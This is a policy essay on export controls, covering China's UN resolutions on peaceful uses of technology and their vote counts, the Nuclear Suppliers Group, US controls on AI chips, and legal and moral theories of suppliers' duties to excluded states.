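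The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 4 December, again Beijing time. Asked about it that day, Guo welcomed the result and said that the technology gap between North and South was widening as AI advanced. *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* (Wan and Cao, 2026), a dispatch from the state news agency Xinhua, quotes him as saying the vote showed that abusing export controls and building a "technological iron curtain" are unpopular. Dunya News' *Beijing warns against tech 'iron curtain' of export controls* (2026), which carries an AFP story, links the same remark to the chip dispute and does not mention the resolution. The head of the chipmaker Nvidia had testified to the US Congress about smuggling hours earlier. Both contexts fit, since Guo was using a vote on peaceful uses in general to condemn the kind of controls that Washington places on chips.

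### Why China came to ask for less

China asked for less as its complaint grew. In its 2022 paper, the ministry proposed that the Assembly look into a new global regime that would be "universal, comprehensive and non-discriminatory". It would host talks on export control rules and lists for all countries, match states that needed technology with states that could provide it, and manage a voluntary fund. China also suggested yearly committee meetings, a high-level conference every two years, and a UN expert or working group on the subject. It wanted the NSG, Wassenaar and the other regimes to be open to "all interested and eligible countries".

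The 2024 working paper does not propose a new regime or a UN group. It calls for developing countries to be able to take part in making rules and building institutions, which it describes as an inalienable right of all UN members. The older formula about universal agreements appears only in the paper's last sentence, as something the Non-Aligned Movement keeps emphasising. China also assures suppliers that the resolution leaves their sovereignty over export controls intact, and suggests that a UN dialogue could improve the regimes' "legitimacy and authority".

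China has not explained the retreat, but it makes sense as a way to win votes. Governments lose little by agreeing that restrictions are increasing. Members of the regimes would find it harder to accept a demand to open them to everyone, because they would lose the right to choose who joins. The phrase "in line with their respective mandates" lets each regime keep its admission rules. A member government that found the 2022 wording awkward could therefore vote for the 2024 wording without promising to change anything. Brazil, which belongs to the NSG, moved from abstaining to voting yes in 2024.

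The concession has left the resolutions with little practical content. Apart from dialogue, the only step the 2024 text encourages is drafting guiding principles "as appropriate". American licensing notices are a better guide than the resolutions to whether Chinese companies will get advanced chips. China evidently recognises this, since it also challenged the American controls at the World Trade Organization, five days after the Assembly adopted the 2022 resolution.

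### The votes, and who moved

Maletta and colleagues give the figures for the first three resolutions. The last column shows the rest of the UN's 193 members. For 2026, Wan and Cao report that Guo described the vote in favour as high, but they give no numbers.

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 78 | 53 | 32 | 30 |
| 2022 | 94 | 53 | 28 | 18 |
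| 2024 | 105 | 53 | 24 | 11 |
| 2026 | "high vote" | no figure | no figure | no figure |

In 2024, for the first time, more than half of all UN members voted yes. China had gained 27 votes in three years, while the number of no votes stayed at 53. Abstentions fell by 8, and the number of states that did not vote fell by 19. Most of China's net gain therefore matches the fall in non-voting, which suggests that China was good at getting sympathetic or indifferent delegations to vote, rather than at winning over opponents.

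There were 53 no votes in both 2022 and 2024, but they didn't all come from the same states. Argentina moved from abstaining to voting no, so at least one other state must have stopped voting no. Brazil moved from abstaining to voting yes at the end of its term chairing the NSG.

Argentina and Brazil have similar nuclear policies. They share a joint inspectorate, and both gave warnings about export controls while chairing the NSG. Their votes still moved in different directions, which would be surprising if the votes reflected the governments' opinions of export controls. Between the two votes, Argentina elected Javier Milei, who turned its foreign policy sharply towards the United States, while Brazil stayed close to China and the other large developing countries. Maletta and colleagues do not explain either switch, but alignment with Washington or Beijing seems a better guess than a change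 of mind about licensing.

The votes also don't divide neatly between suppliers and excluded states. Five NSG members voted yes every time: China, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and South Africa. In 2024 Brazil also voted yes and Mexico abstained, so at most 41 members could have voted no. At least 12 of that year's 53 opponents were therefore outside the group. Some excluded states apparently prefer the present arrangement to the one China was offering, or prefer to vote with the states that run it.

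Jordan, Namibia, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates adhere to the NSG's guidelines without belonging to it, and all four voted yes each time. India, which also adheres, abstained. These governments use the suppliers' lists at home, so they probably resent having no say in the controls rather than oppose the controls themselves.

### What a yes vote shows

The wording of the 2021 and 2022 texts does not support counting each yes vote as opposition to American chip controls, as China would like. The texts do not mention chips, artificial intelligence or the United States, and the only treaties they name are those on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They criticise "undue" restrictions without defining the word. They also call on states not to keep restrictions incompatible with their obligations, and every supplier believes its own controls pass this test. A government could consistently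 vote yes and think the United States is right to keep its best chips from the Chinese army.

China named semiconductors in its April 2022 position paper but left them out of the resolution that December, two months after the American chip rule. The Assembly therefore did not have to decide about chips in that vote. China may have wanted to keep the nuclear wording that others already accepted, or it may have expected to lose votes by asking smaller states to take sides.

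The resolutions also gather up grievances that have little to do with one another. Maletta and colleagues trace several of them:

- Egypt rejects any attempt to make the IAEA's additional protocol a condition of nuclear cooperation.
- Saudi Arabia opposes agreements outside the NPT that keep developing countries from technology.
- Pakistan accuses nuclear suppliers of giving India special treatment.
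- Cuba and Iran use the debates to attack American and European sanctions.
- Quarrels over access to vaccines during the Covid-19 pandemic have sharpened an older dispute about biological technology.

These countries can all use the phrase "undue restrictions", and each means something different by it. Egypt's complaint concerns inspections, and Cuba's would remain even if the United States lifted every chip control. China joins them by describing itself as the largest developing country and a victim of the same practices, but the United States restricts chips to China because it regards China as a military rival.

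The sponsors' response to the UN's request for details is a better measure of how much they cared. The 2021 resolution asked the Secretary-General to invite all members to identify undue restrictions and suggest remedies. The resulting report of June 2022 lists replies from 32 governments and the European Union. Only 10 of the 27 sponsors are among them, and none of the 13 African sponsors. This does not prove indifference, since small foreign ministries often lack the staff to answer such requests and the deadline was about four months away. But without those replies, China's claim to speak for African buyers lacks evidence from the African governments that sponsored its resolution.

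Critics also point to how China gathers support. Before the 2024 vote it hosted the leaders of 53 African countries at a summit in Beijing. According to Maletta and colleagues, the joint declaration called peaceful use of technology "an inalienable right conferred by international law on all countries", nearly the same phrase as in China's 2022 paper. It also committed every signatory to support the coming resolution. If all 53 had kept that promise, they would have cast just over half of the 105 yes votes. A vote promised at a summit on trade and aid is weaker evidence of a country's view on the resolution than one given freely.

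China's papers contain an answer to this, though they were not written to provide one. In 2022 the ministry pointed out that the Non-Aligned Movement had complained about undue restrictions in every summit document since its 1998 meeting in Durban, long before any dispute over AI chips. The timing of the votes also helps China's case, since 94 states voted yes in 2022, two years before the Beijing summit. Lobbying may well have increased the total and brought in delegations that had been absent, but China did not invent the grievance. Western governments also lobby for UN votes, and this is not usually taken to mean that their supporters are insincere.

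The votes do show that a growing number of governments will say in public, against American opposition, that export controls hold developing countries back and that the UN should discuss them. This matters to suppliers because they rely on states outside the regimes to adopt the regimes' control lists voluntarily and to stop suspicious cargoes in transit, and governments that regard the rules as fair are more likely to help. The votes do not show how many of those governments would want advanced American chips to reach China, or would give up their own access to the chips to defend the principle.

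### The vote on AI governance

In November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial questions, voted on an AI governance draft that addressed access to AI more directly. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing a UN press release of 25 November, reports 79 votes for the draft, 57 against and 47 abstentions. The United States and the European Union had objected to it. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) gives the same figures for and against but 42 abstentions.

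Russia, not China, tabled this draft. Kommersant lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-authors. The draft leaves out military uses of AI and was due to go to the full Assembly in December. According to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), by the Russian legal news agency RAPSI, it backs two UN bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Russian diplomat Dmitry Chumakov presented it as support for countries that want a digital future without "diktat" from a few states and corporations. *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ* (Aleshin, 2026), written for Russian state television, summarises the sponsors' main concern as preventing AI from becoming the monopoly of chosen states or companies and giving developing countries wider access to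 it.

This is close to China's argument about chips, but it got 26 fewer yes votes than China's resolution did in 2024 and about twice as many abstentions. The comparison is rough. Russia has fewer friends at the UN than China, particularly since it invaded Ukraine, and many states may have abstained because of the sponsor or because they saw no need for another text on AI. Still, the result is a reason not to count votes on peaceful uses as a majority against American control of AI, since yes votes fell well short of half the membership when the subject was AI itself.

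Using the Second Committee did not produce agreement either. In its 2022 submission to the United Nations, Australia had recommended that committee for discussing technology for development, because the subject would raise "unnecessary challenges, sensitivities and distractions" in a disarmament forum. Russia's draft went to the Second Committee and left out military uses, but the committee still split. The disagreement seems to be about how much authority the UN should have over AI, so changing committees will not resolve it.

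### China as a supplier

China is itself a supplier, with a seat and therefore a veto in the NSG. In 2022 the ministry called the existing regimes important, said that China draws on their control lists, and promised to support the NSG's development. In 2024 it added that "necessary" export controls reduce risks and provide a stable environment for development. On this view, China objects only to controls that suppliers use for geopolitical ends, and its position resembles South Africa's.

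The defence is partly fair, but it depends on China applying its principles where it has a veto. China has opposed India's application to the NSG because India is outside the NPT. Many governments think this is a good reason, but it is also a supplier's judgement about who is fit to belong. China's call for open regimes allows for such judgements by including the word "eligible".

China's own export controls are harder to reconcile with its case. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals needed for strong magnets in cars, missiles and factory machinery, so it has a chokepoint too. In April 2025 it began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths to any destination. That October it announced controls on foreign-made goods that contain even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, but it suspended these a month later as part of a truce with Washington. In 2022 China had denounced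 this kind of control over foreign-made goods as long-arm jurisdiction.

The ministry's papers suggest two replies. The first is that all states have a sovereign right to control dual-use goods for their security, according to the 2024 paper, and rare earths do go into weapons. The second is that China has taken what it calls "necessary countermeasures" against countries that restrict it. This has some force against the United States, but none against an Indian carmaker that cannot get magnets, since India placed no chip controls on China. Washington also appeals to sovereignty, and if that is enough to justify Chinese licensing of rare earths, China must explain why it does not justify American licensing of chips.

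AI software may be the next test of the ministry's principle. Dunya News reports that Beijing has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools trained on sensitive data and capable of hacking. Such a rule has a plausible security reason. But a hospital or bank could also use these tools to find and repair weaknesses in its own systems, and by the ministry's principle every developing country has an inalienable right to that peaceful use. To run the controls, Chinese officials would have to decide which foreign buyers they trust.

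## The supplier states' defence

Supplier states say that nuclear export controls benefit all countries, including those that have to apply for licences. They defend chip controls mainly by citing the military risk from one buyer, China. The defence of nuclear controls is stronger because a treaty and an international inspectorate support it.

### Common conditions for nuclear sales

Article III.2 of the NPT already obliges parties to require safeguards on specialised nuclear sales, so suppliers could choose only whether to set their conditions separately or together.

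Common conditions keep a strict supplier from losing orders to a lax one. The suppliers argue that buyers gain too, because they know in advance what any seller will require, and because sellers will offer more if they have less reason to fear that their goods will end up in a bomb.

A supplier with no say over what happens to its nuclear exports would probably sell fewer of them. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India within days of the 1974 Indian explosion, for which India had used a Canadian reactor. This one case can't show that nuclear trade in general would shrink without the NSG, and NPT safeguards would give sellers much of the same assurance.

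The United States now has 25 agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation. According to Maletta and colleagues, they cover 49 countries as well as the IAEA and Euratom, the European Union's nuclear community. The partners accept safeguards and physical security standards, and the cooperation brings them equipment, technical help and exchanges of experts.

Suppliers also point out that the NSG makes no collective decisions on licences and bans no country. Maletta and colleagues conclude that critics should direct much of their complaint at individual governments instead. This is right about formal responsibility, since Sweden is responsible if it refuses a buyer. But it weakens the suppliers' other argument, because buyers get less predictability than suppliers suggest when each member decides its own licences.

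### Free lists and Resolution 1540

Economists call something a public good if nobody can be kept from benefiting and one user's benefit leaves no less for others. The suppliers say they provide one because having fewer nuclear weapons programmes makes every country safer, including those that didn't help prevent them, and because the NSG's control lists are free for any government to copy.

Specialists from the member states review the lists every year, and the group publishes an explanation of each change. Maletta and colleagues argue that if every government had to follow developments in centrifuges, lasers and machine tools by itself, even the best-equipped licensing authorities would struggle, and smaller ones probably couldn't do it at all.

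Governments need such lists because UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, obliges all states to control materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons but doesn't specify which goods. A small trading country can meet much of the nuclear part of this duty by copying the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists into its own law. In 2015 the group's chair reported that 79 UN members had adopted nuclear control lists, well above the number of governments in the group.

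Countries that make no nuclear equipment matter to export controls because smugglers use their ports. The network run by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan reportedly used more than 30 shipping points to supply weapons programmes in Libya and North Korea. Reitmann (2023), in *Reforming the ‘London Club’*, uses this example to argue that the NSG should persuade more states to follow its guidelines rather than admit more members. He thinks that most states outside the group have neither the resources nor the interest to take part, and that each new member makes consensus harder.

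Resolution 1540 gives good support for export controls but little guidance on how strict they should be. It requires states to control sensitive goods but not to refuse them to any particular buyer, and it leaves rights under the NPT unchanged. The Non-Aligned states could also object that the fifteen-member Security Council imposed it on everyone else, although Pakistan, Algeria and other members of the movement then on the Council voted for it.

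The NPT's parties gave the suppliers some backing in 2010. Their final document encouraged states to use "multilaterally negotiated and agreed guidelines" when they design national controls. NSG members take this to mean the NSG's guidelines. However, the document doesn't name the group, and a critic could fairly reply that the Non-Aligned Movement doesn't regard guidelines that 48 governments negotiated among themselves as multilateral.

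The public-goods argument shows that the controls are valuable, but not that suppliers should set them alone. Everyone may gain from fewer bombs, but a country that can't buy a machine tool for its factories gives up more than a country that never wanted one. Reitmann, who defends the NSG, accepts part of this. He calls nuclear export controls "a global public good" and concludes that all states should have some access to the discussions. He would have the group start by publishing agendas and national statements from its yearly plenary.

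According to Reitmann, a handful of members resisted earlier proposals of this kind, and he expected China and Russia in particular to resist his. If he is right about China, it is calling at the United Nations for openness that it would oppose in a group where it has a veto.

### Could the United Nations keep the lists?

Suppliers have a practical objection to moving the work to a universal body, as China proposed in 2022. Such a body would presumably decide by consensus, like the NSG, but with 193 governments instead of 48. Maletta and colleagues expect it to have even more trouble assessing new technology and deciding on controls in time. If it voted by majority instead, its decisions would still take effect only through national laws. Since the guidelines aren't binding, many outvoted governments might not apply them, and national controls would then diverge.

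This is a convincing reply to the 2022 proposal, because a list that arrives years late is of little use against a smuggler who orders this year's equipment. But the NSG's record has worsened. Reitmann reports that tensions between members have made the guidelines and lists hard to amend, and since 2022 the members have several times failed to agree even on a public statement after their plenary.

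The objection also applies only to the technical work. It takes specialists and confidential information about smuggling to decide whether a new type of laser belongs on a list, but not to decide whether suppliers may demand an additional protocol. All the parties to the NPT could settle questions of principle, as they did in 1995 when they endorsed full-scope safeguards, and leave the lists to the suppliers.

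### What suppliers told the General Assembly

Supplier states had to make this case in public during the debates on China's resolutions on peaceful uses. The United Nations' *First Committee Considers Constraints on Dual-Use Technology Exports* summarises the November 2022 session at which many of them explained their votes. Czechia, speaking for the European Union, said China's draft created a false choice between peaceful use and export control, and described the regimes' criteria as non-discriminatory and open for all states to follow. Japan argued that strict controls build confidence between trading partners. Canada saw no benefit in a new non-proliferation system.

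Several of them also argued that the charge lacked evidence. Czechia pointed out that the Secretary-General's report that year found no sign that existing controls were excessive. The American delegate said his delegation had checked every country's submission and found no example of the non-proliferation regime hampering a country's economic development. He added that half of the submissions disagreed with the resolution's premise.

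This argument is weaker than it sounds. The report collected only the views that governments chose to send, and most of the resolution's sponsors sent none, so the number of submissions is poor evidence of what controls do. But the critics had an open invitation to document their losses, and it's fair to hold their failure to do so against them.

New Zealand voted no again in November 2024. In *United Nations General Assembly*, a statement from the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, the country's delegate denied that suppliers place undue restrictions on exports and that unilateral coercive measures violate international law. She said New Zealand had seen no evidence that removing the export control regimes would help sustainable development. But the resolution hadn't proposed removing them. She also acknowledged that its text had changed that year.

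New Zealand also opposed two individual paragraphs. The United Nations records that the committee kept one of them, the preamble's eighteenth paragraph, by 87 votes to 53, with 22 abstentions. A month later, the whole resolution got 105 votes in the Assembly. Attendance may explain some of the difference, but some governments probably supported the resolution without liking everything in it.

The suppliers also became more willing to name China. Maletta and colleagues report that in 2024 they described China's own policy of military-civil fusion as the real challenge to multilateral export controls. That October, the head of the Czech foreign ministry's Control Policies Department delivered one of the speeches that Maletta and colleagues cite, *First Committee* (Permanent Mission of the Czech Republic to the United Nations, 2024). The suppliers were now using a general debate about peaceful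 uses to defend controls on chips.

### The case for controlling chips

Because no treaty covers chips, supplier states begin their defence with sovereignty. Every state may decide what leaves its territory, and no state has promised to sell China advanced processors. This argument works well when the Netherlands refuses to license the export of a lithography machine, but less well for the American foreign direct product rule, which covers chips that were never on American territory.

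Washington could reply that American tools made these chips, and that the tools' owner may set conditions on their use. But many of the conditions came after the sale. Steinfeld, in *Chips, China and Choke Points*, counts eight versions of the rule, most of which Washington issued after 2018. A foundry that had already built its production lines around American machines could hardly have agreed to them in advance. Sovereignty also gives a state only the right to refuse, whether out of spite or to prevent a war, so a supplier still has to justify its refusal.

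The main reason suppliers give for the controls is China's military-civil fusion, which the US State Department defined in 2020 as "the elimination of barriers" between China's civilian research and commercial sectors and its military and defence industries. Licensing officers normally ask who the buyer is and what it will do with the goods. If a Chinese cloud company has to share what it has with the army, even honest answers to those questions are of little use.

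Chips make the problem worse because the same processor can train a translation model one day and run a weapons simulation the next, with no inspector there to notice. The safest policy for a supplier is therefore to refuse the most capable chips to the whole country. The United States moved in this direction in December 2020, when it put SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, on the Entity List. It would by default refuse export licences for items needed only to make chips at 10 nanometres or below, to keep those items from supporting China's "military modernization efforts".

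The argument from military-civil fusion doesn't depend on China being unusually wicked. The United States also buys commercial technology for its armed forces, and China would have the same reason to withhold something the Pentagon needed. Suppliers also don't have to show that fusion is complete. Some barriers between China's civilian and military industries presumably remain, and many Chinese firms may never work with the army. But an American official who can't tell which ones do has a reason to refuse them all.

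The argument has limits. Almost anything that makes China richer also helps its army in the end, so suppliers need to explain why they restrict only advanced chips. The best answer is that these chips contribute much more to weapons design and military AI than ordinary goods do, and that civilian buyers can manage with weaker ones. Military-civil fusion is also not a reason to refuse buyers in Indonesia or Kenya. To refuse them, a supplier has to show that they would pass the chips on or misuse them.

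The third argument is that advanced AI is dangerous to everyone. BIS used it to justify the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, arguing that advanced models could help people without expert training make weapons of mass destruction and could support powerful cyberattacks. The rule would have been the first to control exports of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model.

This argument comes closest to the public-goods argument for nuclear controls, since an excluded state also suffers if someone uses AI to make a pathogen. But export controls restrict only foreign buyers, so an American company can buy the same chips and train an equally dangerous model. The controls may prevent some actors from getting such models and give governments time to write safety rules, but they do nothing about the risk from those who can still buy the chips. Most NSG members, by contrast, accept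 full-scope inspections of their own nuclear industries.

### What American officials say the controls are for

The defence of the chip controls is weakest where American officials have described their aims. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave the best-known statement in September 2022, three weeks before the first broad chip rule. He said export controls could be more than a preventive tool and could serve as a "new strategic asset" that would impose costs on adversaries and, over time, "degrade their battlefield capabilities".

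That is still a military aim. But in the same speech Sullivan said the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, and no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead. A month earlier Biden had signed the CHIPS Act, which provided $52.7 billion for the American chip industry.

The law behind the controls allows for this. According to a 2024 US Senate subcommittee report quoted by Steinfeld, BIS may run export controls largely as it sees fit, provided among other things that it directs them at "preserving military, scientific, and technological advantages", of which only the military ones are plainly about defence.

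The second Trump administration has been at least as open about competition. Its America First Trade Policy of January 2025 promised to keep using export controls to limit transfers of advanced technology to China. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 described denying computing power to adversaries as a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security. That month the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, defended selling China weaker chips by arguing that Chinese developers would come to depend on American technology.

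When BIS moved to case-by-case review for some chips in January 2026, it required exporters to show that sales to China would not leave American customers short. That condition protects American buyers and has no obvious connection with the Chinese army.

### Defending a control with two motives

A bad or selfish motive doesn't make an export control wrong. A pharmacist who refuses to sell poison to a man who has threatened his neighbour does the right thing, even if she also dislikes him. If she refuses to sell him aspirin as well, the threat doesn't explain that refusal. Similarly, a government can defend a control by its better motive as long as that motive would justify the whole control by itself.

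Nuclear suppliers mostly pass this test. They had commercial motives from the start, and Maletta and colleagues note that the United States uses its cooperation agreements to advance its foreign and economic interests. But the NSG's main conditions, which are safeguards and physical protection, make sense on security grounds alone. The commercial motive explains only why suppliers wanted every supplier to apply the same conditions.

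Chip controls only partly pass this test. The risk that the Chinese army will use the most advanced processors is reason enough to withhold them, whatever else Washington hopes to gain. A government that wants to prevent a particular military use can specify which chips are too powerful to sell and leave the rest unrestricted. The aim of keeping the largest possible lead has no such stopping point, because almost any sale could help a competitor catch up.

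The two aims can also conflict, which makes it easier to see which one is behind a policy. Lutnick's argument for selling weaker chips is commercial, and it led to more trade with China. Defenders of the 2026 change could say, perhaps rightly, that these chips had become less dangerous as newer ones overtook them, but an army can still do as much with a chip after a better one appears. Unless American officials can explain how the military risk changed, either the earlier refusals went further than security required or the later sales gave up some security for other benefits.

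Even if the motive is security, the controls also have to work. Steinfeld takes the aims of American policy as given and argues that the controls may defeat those aims by pushing the Chinese government and Chinese firms to invest in their own technology, including in directions that Washington can't control. If he is right, the security argument weakens with every Chinese substitute. A delay of some years could still be worthwhile, so his objection applies more to particular controls than to all of them.

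A buyer has little chance to test any of this. BIS hears appeals against its own refusals and is exempt from most of the procedural rules that bind other American agencies. Courts usually defer to the government on national security.

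## The case for treating control as a responsibility

Suppliers who defend their controls by appealing to sovereignty adopt the privilege framing, under which a supplier may sell or refuse as it chooses and owes excluded states nothing. A third position, the responsibility framing, accepts that somebody has to control dangerous technology and that the few producers are well placed to do it. But it holds that having a chokepoint gives a state duties to other states, including those it refuses to supply.

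"Responsibility" can refer to different duties. An American official could use it to mean that Washington must keep chips from China, and a Kenyan minister to mean that Washington must let Kenya buy them. Asking who owes what to whom helps to tell these meanings apart.

### What a right to refuse amounts to

The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) showed that people use the word "right" for several different relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* defines the two that matter most here:

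- A has a *privilege* to do something if and only if A has no duty not to do it. Anyone may pick up a shell on a beach in this sense.
- A has a *claim* that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. An employee has a claim to her wages.

Each relation has a counterpart for the other party. If A has a claim against B, B has a duty to A. If A has only a privilege, B has what Hohfeld's followers call a "no-claim", meaning B can't demand that A act otherwise.

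Suppose a Kenyan university wants a thousand AI chips and the United States refuses the licence. If Washington has a privilege to refuse, Kenya has no claim to the chips, so the refusal doesn't wrong Kenya, even if Kenya thinks it foolish. The privilege also gives Washington little, because Kenya has no duty to do without the chips. It may buy Chinese ones or try to make its own, and other suppliers have no duty to join the refusal.

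Hohfeld also distinguished *powers*, which are abilities to change someone's rights or duties, from *immunities*, which protect people against such changes. When BIS puts a Chinese chip designer on the Entity List, it exercises a power over a Taiwanese foundry's sales by giving the foundry a new duty under American law. A privilege to keep one's own goods at home doesn't include that power, so a supplier that relies on the foreign direct product rule needs a further argument.

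If a supplier has a duty, somebody has a claim against it. Writers who call control a responsibility disagree about who that is, and the supplier's duty depends on the answer. The claim could belong to the people whom a misused technology would injure, the states affected by a supplier's decisions, or the states that need the technology.

### A duty to prevent harm

A sale can injure people who take no part in it. On this view, a supplier therefore has a duty to refuse a buyer who is likely to build a bomb. Article III.2 of the NPT already places a limited duty of this kind on nuclear exporters, who owe it to the treaty's other parties.

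*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would create a much broader duty for chips. Parties would need authorisation from a joint technical body to sell AI chips or the machines that make them, and the body would track every transfer. It would normally approve sales of chips between parties and refuse sales to outsiders, but it would not presume approval for chipmaking machines, even between parties. An executive council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year, so that nobody could build up enough capacity to break out of the agreement quickly.

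Washington used its own discretion when it relaxed its licensing of some chips for China in January 2026. Under the draft, a party that relaxed its rules for an outsider would break a promise to all the other parties, and they could complain about the sale.

An excluded state benefits from this duty only as a possible victim. Kenya could demand that suppliers not equip a hostile neighbour, but it could not demand chips for its own university. It would have no complaint if Washington refused the university for purely commercial reasons. The duty doesn't justify a refusal that prevents no harm, but it doesn't forbid one either, so the supplier relies on its privilege instead.

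The duty is more demanding at home. If a certain kind of AI model is dangerous enough to justify keeping chips from foreigners, a supplier that takes the duty seriously must also stop its own companies from building it.

### A duty to answer for decisions

The Israeli international lawyer Eyal Benvenisti developed the main theory behind this reading in his 2013 article "Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity". As he summarised it in *AJIL Symposium* (Benvenisti 2013), governments make everyday decisions that shape the lives of foreigners far away, who have no meaningful part in those decisions, either directly or through their own governments. He was writing about sovereignty in general, but chip licensing fits the description well.

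He gives three grounds for thinking that governments owe these foreigners something:

- Self-determination is supposed to let peoples run their own lives. If each people exercises it only within its own borders, decisions taken elsewhere can leave others with little control over theirs.
- All individuals have equal moral worth, so a government must justify treating foreigners differently from its citizens.
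- The earth belongs to everyone, so a state must explain its exclusive use of a part of it.

The last ground suits uranium deposits better than lithography machines, because the machines are not a natural resource. The second is probably the most useful for export controls, because it applies to any technology and requires only a justification.

Benvenisti derives three duties from these grounds. States must take foreigners' interests into account, give those affected a voice, and accommodate their interests where the state loses nothing by doing so, or, in a catastrophe, even where it loses something. These duties hold whether or not other states reciprocate. A government may still put its own citizens first.

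BIS would therefore have to consider how its rule affects buyers like the Kenyan university and hear their objections. It could still refuse if it thought the university would pass the chips on. The duties to listen and explain would have most of the practical effect. The duty to accommodate would seldom decide a case, since a supplier can nearly always point to some drawback, such as a small risk of diversion or a longer wait for an American customer.

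Benvenisti argues that international law already contains duties like these. One of his examples is that a coastal state may not close an international strait to peaceful shipping, even in its own waters. This is the closest legal parallel to a supply chokepoint, because the duty comes from the state's position and not from a promise to any shipowner. The parallel is imperfect because straits are natural, whereas firms and governments spent decades and vast sums building the chip industry, and because a passing ship takes nothing from the coastal state.

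Benvenisti's trustee state would give outsiders an effective voice and make decision-makers accountable to them. This is narrower than the duty to hand over benefits that the word "trustee" suggests. In *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2015), he denies that he is offering a theory of global justice. He objects that taxes moving resources from rich to poor still treat the poor "as objects rather than as agents".

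Benvenisti also knows the word's history. In 1885 the European powers professed concern for the well-being of Africans while dividing up their land at the Berlin conference, and the League of Nations later used trusteeship to justify a new form of colonialism. He keeps the word partly because of this history. He argues that people should distrust trustees, so trustees have to prove that they are serving others' interests. A more appealing word such as "stewardship" would prompt less distrust.

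The theory has since gained some standing. The International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity" in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. International Law Reporter's *Benvenisti* (2026) gives the abstract of an essay in which he argues that the opinion supports his view in several respects. But the court was discussing what states owe to future generations, so a chip buyer could not get a licence by citing the opinion.

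A 2013 post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, *Eyal Benvenisti's World Is Already Here (Even in the United States)*, suggests how a government might put the duty into practice. American agencies must already study the environmental consequences of many federal actions, and they could study the consequences for foreigners in the same way. Before issuing a new chip rule, BIS would publish an assessment of the rule's effects on buyers in, say, Kenya and Indonesia. An agency can complete such a study and go ahead regardless, which makes the duty weak but also easier for a supplier to accept.

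A Völkerrechtsblog article on AI chips goes further, calling for a principled and public basis for classifying countries, a real role for affected states in setting the criteria, and some procedure for review. It concedes that technologically strong states would still have the most influence over what counts as principled. As a precedent for modest improvement, it cites the Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom, brought in more states and published its control lists.

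In *Rebuilding nuclear credibility through fair energy access*, Batool, who works at a research institute in Islamabad, similarly calls on the Nuclear Suppliers Group to judge applicants outside the NPT on their safeguards, export controls and non-proliferation record rather than their political ties. Those terms would not guarantee Pakistan membership because, as Batool acknowledges, its past illicit transfers still trouble some members.

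### A trust that includes access

In private law, a trustee controls property but has to use it for the beneficiaries. If suppliers hold a chokepoint on trust in this fuller sense, the excluded states are among the beneficiaries. A supplier may refuse a sale to prevent harm, but it breaches the trust by withholding the technology from a buyer who would use it safely.

The idea dates back to at least 1758, when the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel wrote that a state owes another whatever it owes itself, as far as the other really needs help and the giver can provide it without neglecting its own duties. Gandhi asked the rich to hold their wealth as trustees for the poor. Benvenisti cites both, and points out that Vattel also defended European settlement of land he thought its inhabitants did not need.

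The modern version comes from international relations. *Special Responsibilities*, a 2012 book by Bukovansky, Clark and colleagues, examines the belief that some states have unique obligations in managing global problems. They argue that power alone doesn't explain why a state takes on such a role or why others accept it in that role. They also make the moral claim that these responsibilities should go to the states and other actors best able to help the people most vulnerable to a global risk, who depend on what those actors do.

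One argument about climate change is that the United States must help because its emissions did much to create the problem, because it has the means, and because it can act without impoverishing its own people. For chips, the United States and its partners plainly have the means, and buyers elsewhere plainly depend on them. But American firms didn't make anyone poorer by designing good processors. The responsibility is therefore easier to establish when a government blocks a sale that a firm wants to make, because the government is then a cause of the buyer's difficulty. It is harder to show that a government must supply chips to a country that could not have afforded them anyway.

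Walt (2013), in a review of *Special Responsibilities*, objects that great powers rarely behave like this. He suggests that the United States and Russia may have cut their nuclear arsenals to save money and steady their relations, not because they felt a duty under the NPT. He thinks powerful states cooperate most readily when they see a narrow self-interest in it. This is a good reason not to expect suppliers to accept a trust out of conscience. But they may still have a duty, and most proposals for AI chips also try to give them a selfish reason to cooperate.

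Under the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", which governments wrote into the UN climate convention of 1992, every party must protect the climate and developed countries must take the lead. The convention also recognises that how well developing countries meet their commitments will depend on whether developed countries provide the promised money and technology. A similar principle for export controls would require every state to prevent misuse, and would also require suppliers to share the benefits of what they control.

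The climate principle is awkward to apply to chips for two reasons. Rich countries' emissions caused much of the climate problem, so paying for part of the remedy is partly compensation. And a solar panel given to a poor country doesn't add to global warming, whereas a shipment of advanced chips can add to the danger the controls are meant to reduce. Even on climate, as Walt notes, agreement on the principle has been fragile because rising industrial powers such as China and India also have to act. China would be just as hard to place in a chip agreement, because it calls itself a developing country but controls chokepoints of its own.

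The table compares the privilege framing with the three readings of responsibility. Apart from treaty rules such as Article III.2, these are mostly moral claims or proposals, not existing law.

| | What the supplier must do | Who has a claim | What an excluded state can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege to refuse | Nothing | Nobody | Nothing, though it may look elsewhere |
| Duty to prevent harm | Refuse dangerous sales | Those whom misuse would injure | That suppliers not equip states or groups that threaten it |
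| Duty to answer | Publish criteria, hear objections, give reasons, allow review | Every state the decision affects | A hearing and a reasoned decision, which may still be a refusal |
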